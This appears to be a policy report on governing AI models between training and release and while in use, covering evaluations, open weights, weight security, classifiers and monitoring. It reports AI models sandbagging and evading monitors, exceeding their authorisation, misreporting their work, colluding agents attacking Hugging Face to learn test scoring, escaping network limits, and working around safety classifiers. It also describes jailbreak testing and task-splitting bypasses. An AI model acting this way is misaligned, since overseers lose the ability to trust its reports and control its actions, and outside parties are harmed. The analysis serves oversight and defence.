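Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. On Anthropic's own scale, "leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision. The company used its own models to make the ratings.

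The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction and completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

These figures probably overstate how replaceable people have become. Merged code is a poor measure of research because a large amount of routine code counts for more than the idea behind it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

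An independent test suggests the same. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and newer models have appeared since.

Even taken at face value, 26% leaves people in control of the pace. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed,

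speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people = 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

At 80% the same formula gives a factor of five, and at 99% a factor of 100. The formula assumes that the shares measure working time, which Anthropic's may not. Human expertise therefore remains a bottleneck until AI does nearly all the work, and then quickly stops being one.

Until then, controls on people could become more effective. If models do the engineering, a laboratory depends more on the few people who choose the questions and recognise a wrong answer. Ordinary engineers would lose influence, because a company that needs fewer of them can more easily ignore their letters.

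Barnett concludes that restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective if a model can carry out all of AI research. Much of the expertise will then be in the model's weights. Even if a country kept all its leading researchers at home, anyone who stole the weights and had enough chips to run the model could still obtain their skills.

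## What can be decided between the end of training and release?

The period between training and release is the only one that combines such good information about a model with so few copies of it. When a training run ends, everything the model has learned is in a file that only some of the developer's staff can use. They can test what the model does instead of guessing from its chips, its data or the people who built it, and they can still keep it from everyone else.

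The developer's options differ mainly in how easily it can change its mind.

| Decision | Who can run the model | Can the developer reverse it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test further or retrain | Staff and invited testers | Yes | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Keep it for internal use | Staff | Yes, apart from what the model has already done | Agents that do AI research |
| Offer a limited preview | Chosen partners | Yes | GPT-5.6 |
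| Sell access, holding some abilities back | Paying customers | Mostly, by closing the service | GPT-6 Astra |
| Publish the weights | Anyone with enough chips | No | Llama 3.1 |

At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of partners, and it told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI planned to let only a group of testers use GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first.

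Delaying a release affects every waiting customer, and nearly all of them are harmless, so it is as imprecise as a broad ban on chip sales. But the burden is usually light, because customers can keep using the previous model.

### Who can stop a release

In most cases the developer decides. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, a group of employees reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. The framework has two levels of concern, High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical in hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections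 and released the model. A Critical rating therefore calls for more safeguards but does not by itself prevent release. The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before release, so the Commission may learn enough to act only after a model is on sale.

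American states have weaker powers than the EU. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, whereas a company with $20 billion in annual sales could owe the EU $600 million. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets officials block a release. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, and the first version of New York's act would both have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

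A court could still block a release. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June, has asked for a temporary injunction to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

### A trial that changed a release

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model could help people plan how to acquire biological weapons. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten members. The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, according to the system card, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model.

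uplift = score with the model ÷ score without it = 63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

Anthropic had estimated beforehand that an uplift of five would add significant risk, and that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk within its limit. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. It released Opus 4 with classifiers that block dangerous questions about such weapons and with tighter security for the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, had an uplift of 1.7 in the same trial, and Anthropic released it on the same day without these protections.

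Few controls on AI distinguish between two products as finely as this trial did. But the groups were small, and both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 within those margins. A good written plan also does not show that its author could carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic chose the limit, ran the trial and interpreted the result, so the decision depended on its willingness to be cautious when the result was unclear.

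### What tests miss

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs without a failure

A model that carries out a million tasks a day could then misbehave 3,000 times a day.

Testers also have to guess what people will do with the model. Ziosi and colleagues call methods for anticipating misuse immature, because a model's abilities depend on the instructions and tools it gets and on the system around it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their models.

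A model may also behave differently during a test. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests (*sandbagging*) without being detected. The experiment does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it does mean that a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

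GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Its biology results were inconsistent. OpenAI's own scores fell slightly on one group of tests and rose slightly on another. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). That is possible, but testers also use different questions, and small changes in scores may be due to chance.

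Even tests of the same general tendency can disagree. OpenAI's broader evaluations found Astra less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute found it more likely to attack software that other organisations rely on, although nobody had asked for this. The institute simulated everything and tested the model without OpenAI's classifiers for hacking. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, The Next Web reported in September. (Fourteen and three attacks in 48 runs each would give these percentages. If those were the numbers, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%.)

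OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, has a section on the institute's tests. The institute published its own figures more than three weeks later. Customers got a version with the classifiers switched on, so the result did not necessarily call for a delay, but it made the release depend heavily on those classifiers.

Evaluations can also go wrong through ordinary mistakes. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's published scores on a test of health advice because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

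### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan because of the results of its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and did not always accurately report what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used outside tools when this was unsafe.

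Part of the problem was that getting a model to persist can conflict with getting it to stop and ask when it should. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often when a task became difficult, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorisation and describing its work to the user. The company kept the base model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable.

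None of these accounts includes a score, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, since it was facing lawsuits and an upcoming Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. A competitor under less pressure might have released a model with the same results.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a problem similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that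 read its written reasoning.

The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of tests for bad behaviour, even when the model is more capable. It is weaker evidence that the delay fixed the behaviour. OpenAI may have reduced the behaviour enough to meet its standard, or it may have judged what remained acceptable given its other safeguards. An outside regulator would need the test results for both models to tell which.

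### An attack before any release

A model can do harm while the developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

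A law that required tests before release would not have prevented this attack, because it happened during a test. Checks on customers would not have helped either, because the agents had no customers. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in even if OpenAI had decided never to sell the model.

Safeguards may also be weaker in a company's own tests before release than in its public products. Based on tests it ran after the incident, OpenAI believes the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented it. Testers have good reason to switch protections off, since they want to know what the model can do without them, but they then need to run it in a well-isolated environment.

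On 20 September another OpenAI model got round the limits on its internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that it has since resumed training with internet access cut off.

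Existing laws only partly cover this period. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also report certain incidents, but losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies.

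The EU's Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the duty it imposes to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development, so the Commission may have some room to act. A rule aimed at this danger would apply as soon as a model can run. It could require the developer to isolate its tests, watch its agents and report every break-in quickly. Barnett suggests governments could go further and station inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

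### Why nobody can recall published weights

If a developer sells access to a model and then discovers a danger, it can add a classifier, close an account or switch the model off. If it has published the weights, thousands of people may already have copies that it can neither change nor find. The Commission can still order the developer to withdraw the model, but that would not remove those copies.

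Users can also remove the safeguards from their own copies. In 2023 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that it had removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights for less than $200, with little loss of general ability. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, but it works best for keeping narrow factual knowledge out of a model.

The freedom to retrain a model with published weights also has good uses. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had restricted, and published the result. Anyone can retrain such a model without permission, including to remove its refusals about weapons.

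Publication therefore weakens most later controls. Customer checks are useless because there is no seller. The developer cannot monitor conversations, so it cannot see an attack in progress or warn the police. Governments can still try to control the chips that run the model, but this is very hard to enforce because one copy needs so few.

Deleting a model is hard even if the developer never publishes it. During training, many chips hold copies of the weights, and the developer saves more copies. The developer can delete every copy it knows of, but Barnett points out that nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that none is left. A treaty that required states to destroy a dangerous model would have to rely on trust or on monitoring the chips.

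### The lag between closed and open models

Open-weight models usually reach a given ability later than closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. More recent evidence also suggests a lag of months. According to Xiaomi, its MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open-weight models in late September 2026 with a score of about 46 on an index of general ability compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Anthropic warned that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, which implies a lag of three to six months, depending on which version of Mythos it meant.

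These estimates are rough. Developers can train for well-known tests, so an open model may do worse at real work than its scores suggest. The lag in general ability may also differ from the lag in a particular dangerous ability. Even so, when tests show that a closed model has a new dangerous ability, a government probably has some months to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable model. It could use that time to repair software or tighten checks on laboratory orders.

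Supporters of openness have good arguments. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Small companies and poorer countries need not depend on a few American suppliers. Independent researchers can study the model directly, which is how O'Brien and colleagues showed that their filter resisted retraining. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it even when customers rely on it.

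Supporters add that critics should count only the *marginal risk*, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what search engines, textbooks and existing models already allow. The US Commerce Department took a similar view in 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open models, so it recommended that the government watch them for new dangers.

The marginal test is sensible for one release but can mislead over many. If each new open model is only slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last, each passes, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. And if a model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can't withdraw it.

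A developer could instead wait until a closed model of equal ability had been on sale for some months without serious harm. That would use the lag as a trial period and put little burden on harmless users. But the closed model would have had safeguards, so the developer could learn little from its record about what people might do with a copy that has none. The developer would also need to test the open model with its refusals removed and after some retraining, because attackers will make those changes.

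I find the case for openness convincing for models well behind the leading ones, because their abilities are already widespread, but weak for the first model that could give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon, because a mistaken release could not be undone. A ban on publishing such a model could be fairly precise if the tests were good, but it would bind only developers that the government can reach. Some of the strongest open models come from Xiaomi and Z.ai, which are Chinese, so an American or European ban would leave those models available unless China adopted one too.

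### Stolen weights and an export rule that never applied

Weights can become public without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further if only a limited group has them, but that it would be extremely difficult to prove they had succeeded.

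Because a model's weights are a large file, limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them helps protect against theft. Anthropic included such limits in its extra protections for Opus 4.

time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

A one-terabyte file of model weights contains 8 × 10^12 bits. A thief could copy it out in about 22 hours at 100 million bits per second, but would need about three months at one million bits per second, which gives the defenders much more time to notice. Compressing the file to a tenth of its size first would cut the three months to about nine days. Limits on transfer speed do not stop an employee who is allowed to copy the weights.

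A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and proposed five levels of security. It concluded that no company could yet reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, and that reaching it would need help from national security agencies. Those states are also among the ones that chip controls are meant to hold back, and stealing a model would spare them the cost of training it.

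The United States briefly planned to restrict the export of weights as well. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a control on what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that a related provision covered certain weights produced abroad. The Bureau also warned American cloud companies to be alert when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handed over the weights.

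The control did not cover open-weight models. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to put its model on a server outside the group of close allies, but not to publish the model's weights for anyone to download. Leading companies already had strong commercial reasons to keep their weights secret, so the control would mainly have affected where they could install their models.

The control on weights never took effect in practice, because the Bureau gave up enforcing the whole rule two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The November 2026 rule on renting chips formally removed the control and the provision on weights made abroad, as Holland & Knight report. No export control now specifically targets weights.

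Restoring the control would do little against theft, because thieves would ignore a licence requirement. The EU's AI Act addresses theft more directly by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and the computers that hold it. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so.

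## How well do safeguards work while a model is in use?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers handles every question and every answer. It can refuse a request, cut off an answer halfway or close an account. Requests give more direct evidence of what a particular person is trying to do than anything available at earlier stages, so usage safeguards could in principle be very precise. In practice, precision is difficult because dangerous requests are rare and often resemble harmless ones.

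### One request, from login to account closure

Suppose a user of a commercial chatbot asks for help with making a virus more dangerous. Providers arrange their checks differently, but the usual steps are these:

| Step | Information available | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Email address, payment details, sometimes identity documents | Banned customers and users in excluded countries |
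| Input classifier | The request and the conversation so far | An openly dangerous request, before the model answers |
| Trained refusal | The same text, plus the provider's standing instructions | Answers the model has learned not to give |
| Output classifier | The answer as the model writes it | A dangerous answer, partway through |
| Logging | Stored requests and answers | Nothing by itself |
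| Later review | Many conversations, often from one account | Attempts spread over several requests |
| Account closure | The reviewer's findings | Further use through that account |

The developer often learns little about users from the account check. A new customer may need only an email address and a payment card to sign up, and the developer may not know who is using the model through another company's app.

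A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as allowed or forbidden. Early systems checked the question and the answer separately, so an answer in coded language could seem harmless when checked without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing.

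Trained refusal is part of the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, with the classifiers switched off, the model avoided helping with plainly harmful requests in seven languages 94.7% of the time. With the standing instructions Anthropic uses on its own website, the rate rose to 99.5%, while refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from none to 0.34%. Businesses that connect to the model directly write their own instructions, so their users may get less protection. The model also cannot check who is asking, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.

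Later review can catch what the immediate checks miss, though sometimes only after harm has begun. According to Anthropic, the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025 targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The company noticed the activity in mid-September and closed accounts over the following ten days as it identified them.

Monitoring can also reveal actions that nobody asked the model to take. In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the model outputs Anthropic monitored.

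If closing accounts is not enough, a provider can withdraw the whole model. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launching them on 9 June 2026. Both were available again by early July, after export controls on them were lifted (Quartz, 2026).

### What the published tests found

Much of the detailed public evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports automated tests of an early version of its classifiers, in which 86% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against a protected one. A language model judged success by comparing each answer with a checklist of what a useful answer would contain. This early version refused 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23% to the computing needed, which limited its commercial use.

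Cunningham and colleagues then tested four designs by offering people rewards for breaking them. The testers looked for a single method that would get the model to answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious break if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

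| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaks found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

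The last design needs so little compute because it uses a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while it writes. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, whereas even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the compute the older classifiers used. If those added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system adds less than 1%.

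In the month to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this last design on real Claude traffic to see what it would have blocked. The probe passed 5.5% of requests to the classifier, and the system as a whole would have blocked 0.05%, or 500 in every million.

The evidence that the new design costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. If it were no better than the older design, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the reward programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the third design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

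In a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe working alone. But the stored attacks were fixed, whereas people can adapt theirs to a new defence.

Getting past a classifier may also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of disguising an exchange and measured how well the model answered graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Random guessing would score 25%. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

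Anthropic hired outside companies to test how well Fable 5.1's safeguards prevent people from using it for hacking. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests without finding a general method of bypassing the safeguards or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

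The number of hours spent on testing is a poor guide to how secure a system is. Before Fable 5 launched in June, testers in an outside reward programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general method of bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The classifier paper was written entirely by Anthropic employees, and the company engaged most of the outside testers, so checks by a government body like the institute are especially useful.

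Results are also hard to compare across companies, because companies have no common scale for how serious a break in a safeguard is. Anthropic has published a draft scale based on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale, according to Quartz.

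### Why most alarms are false

Even a classifier with a very low error rate will mostly flag harmless people if dangerous requests are rare enough. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and the classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

The safeguard detects 95% of harmful requests, but only 9% of the requests it flags are harmful. Raising detection to 99% would leave that share at about 9%, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 16%. If the false alarm rate were 0.38%, the refusal rate of the early Anthropic system, the share would be about 2%.

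These percentages depend on the share of requests that are dangerous, which nobody knows. A provider can count the requests it refuses, but not the dangerous ones it never noticed. If only one request in a million were dangerous, about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the provider does after an alarm. Being refused one answer is a small burden, and the user can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Closing 1,000 harmless accounts, or reporting their owners to the police, would be much harder to defend. Providers therefore need several possible responses to an alarm. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into those it allows, monitors or blocks.

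Fable 5 shows how broad safeguards can disrupt legitimate use. Its classifiers covered hacking, distillation and most of biology and chemistry, and according to Anthropic they intervened in just under 5% of sessions at launch. If 100 of a million sessions were dangerous and the classifiers caught them all, only about 0.2% of the sessions they intervened in would have been dangerous. The false alarms were less disruptive than they could have been, because the user usually got an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal.

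Some users still found the switch a nuisance. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered it "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms on defensive security work, but says Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses because the company chose a wide safety margin.

### What repeated alarms add

A human reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,095 alarms would need about 180 hours. A popular service handles far more than a million requests, so reviewers have to choose which alarms to read, for example by looking for accounts that set off several.

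Suppose a million customers send 20 requests each. A hundred of these customers are dangerous and each send five dangerous requests, and the classifier has the same error rates as before. If the provider reviews every account with at least three alarms, it finds nearly all the dangerous accounts. If false alarms occur at random, about one harmless customer also reaches three. About 99% of the reviewed accounts are therefore dangerous, even though most single alarms are false.

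False alarms are not random, because some people ask about dangerous subjects every day. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless customers are virologists, security engineers and others whose requests trigger the classifier 10% of the time. About 320 of them would trigger three or more alarms, and the share of reviewed accounts that are dangerous would drop to about 24%.

A reviewer can often tell a virologist from an impostor by looking at months of consistent work or an employer's address. A rule that automatically closed accounts after three alarms would mostly shut out legitimate specialists.

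Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts so that no single account triggers three alarms. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude allegedly used about 24,000 accounts. Stronger identity checks make each new account harder to open, and reviewers can look for accounts that share payment details or send similar requests. Both measures require the provider to collect more information about all its users.

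### One model with different safeguards

Developers can also reduce false alarms by giving known specialists looser safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic offers direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

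The company has separate programmes for the life sciences and for security work, so a vaccine researcher can get help with biology without also getting help with hacking. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws and suggests fixes, benefit from Mythos 5.1 without direct access to it.

The difference between the two versions can be large. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. The test left out the browser's outer defences, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in a later version. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request about hacking, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The classifiers flagged requests consistently throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking skills, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion holds only as long as users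 cannot evade the classifiers.

Fable 5.1's safeguards also let it look for flaws in a program's source code, the text that programmers write, but not in the compiled version that a computer runs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule separates the two groups imperfectly, because some defenders must check software whose source code they cannot get, and attackers can read open-source code.

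OpenAI also restricts some of a model's capabilities depending on the customer. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to widen access to those capabilities beyond the first testers through a programme called Daybreak. Astra carried out the unrequested attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations while running without its hacking classifiers, so customers with fewer safeguards also have to watch the model's own behaviour more carefully.

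In the example with a million customers, moving the 1,000 specialists into a vetted programme would raise the share of reviewed accounts that are dangerous back to about 99%. But the provider would have to choose those specialists well. Large companies and well-known universities can prove who they are more easily than an independent researcher or a small hospital in a poor country. A vetted organisation may also have a dishonest employee or have its password stolen. Because specialists and other customers use the same weights, anyone who stole them would have the unrestricted model.

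Tiered access also makes it harder for outsiders to measure a model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test from 93% to 56%. Some or all of that drop may come from testers marking blocked questions as wrong, rather than from worse answers. A regulator would need results with safeguards to see what the public can do with the model, and results without them to see what a thief or a vetted customer could do.

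### Twenty controls and whom they can stop

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) lists 20 ways to govern a running model. Six monitor its use, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven help verify what ran, for example with signed records of an AI agent's actions. The other seven restrict use, with measures such as filters, limits on the number of requests, and suspension.

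Using product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, Ansari found that 15 of the 20 safeguards have a basis in commercial products already in use. Two more could be ready in two to three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request as a means of control, is speculative. The standard for counting a safeguard as already in use is modest. For example, reporting a model's test results counts, although outsiders cannot verify the reports.

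The study also rates each control against adversaries with different resources and roles:

| Adversary | Controls rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| State that operates the model itself | 0 |

The result is zero largely because nearly all the controls need an operator that applies the filters and keeps honest records, and a state running a model on its own machines can switch those controls off. Three controls are rated "partial" against such a state: secure hardware that can prove what it is running, signed records of an agent's actions, and limits on the number of requests.

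These numbers are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.74, or 0.53 when near misses count as full disagreements. The check did not cover the ratings against adversaries, so the direction of the fall from 13 to zero is more credible than the exact counts.

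Ansari found four different designs for output filtering at the four companies. Amazon sells filters that customers configure, Anthropic applies its own on its servers, OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers can choose to use, and Google lets customers set thresholds for several kinds of harm. Where the customer makes the choice, a careless or dishonest business can weaken the safeguard. If a law required output filtering, a regulator would therefore have to specify who must run the filter and how well it must perform.

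Far more governments can control how AI is used than can control chips or training. A country with no chip factories and few data centres can still set conditions for AI services sold to its citizens.

### Dangerous tasks in harmless pieces

Someone who wants to do harm may never need to send a dangerous request, because a large task can consist of small ones that students, programmers or scientists carry out every day. Even a classifier that judged each request perfectly on its own would let them all through.

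In tests of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards, one of which turned out to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a hacking task into requests that were each allowed under Anthropic's policy. Six of the ten produced no working attack. Anthropic says the other four did so only with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. The company expects less capable models to produce comparable results without Fable 5.1, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little. All the successful attempts took a lot of manual work and targeted flaws that were already public. Splitting a task may be more dangerous when each harmless piece is so difficult that only the best models can do it.

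Reviewing a customer's whole account can reveal a pattern that single requests do not. But someone who uses two providers shows each of them only part of the pattern, and no provider can review requests to a model that an attacker runs on their own computer. Providers could share information about suspicious customers, as banks sometimes do, though this would further reduce privacy.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

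Searching for patterns requires stored conversations. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through other companies' services. It said that some attacks are visible only across many requests and that stored examples help to correct false alarms. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

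Other providers have similar rules. OpenAI keeps records for 30 days by default to detect abuse, though some customers can arrange for it to keep none, and Google keeps them for 60 or 90 days depending on the model, as Ansari reports. A law firm or hospital that has promised its clients confidentiality may be unable to accept these rules, even if its requests are harmless.

Monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes on privacy more than checks on customers who rent chips do, because those checks mostly concern who the customer is and how much computing it uses. People may tell a chatbot about an illness, a legal problem or an unpublished invention. Ansari compares this monitoring to surveillance of communications, and notes that it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws allow enough of it for effective enforcement.

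A classifier that checks answers and stores nothing intrudes less on users' privacy than a 30-day archive, but it cannot connect requests made on different days. A provider could reduce the intrusion by keeping only flagged conversations, but it would then lose the unflagged parts of a task that a user had split across several conversations.

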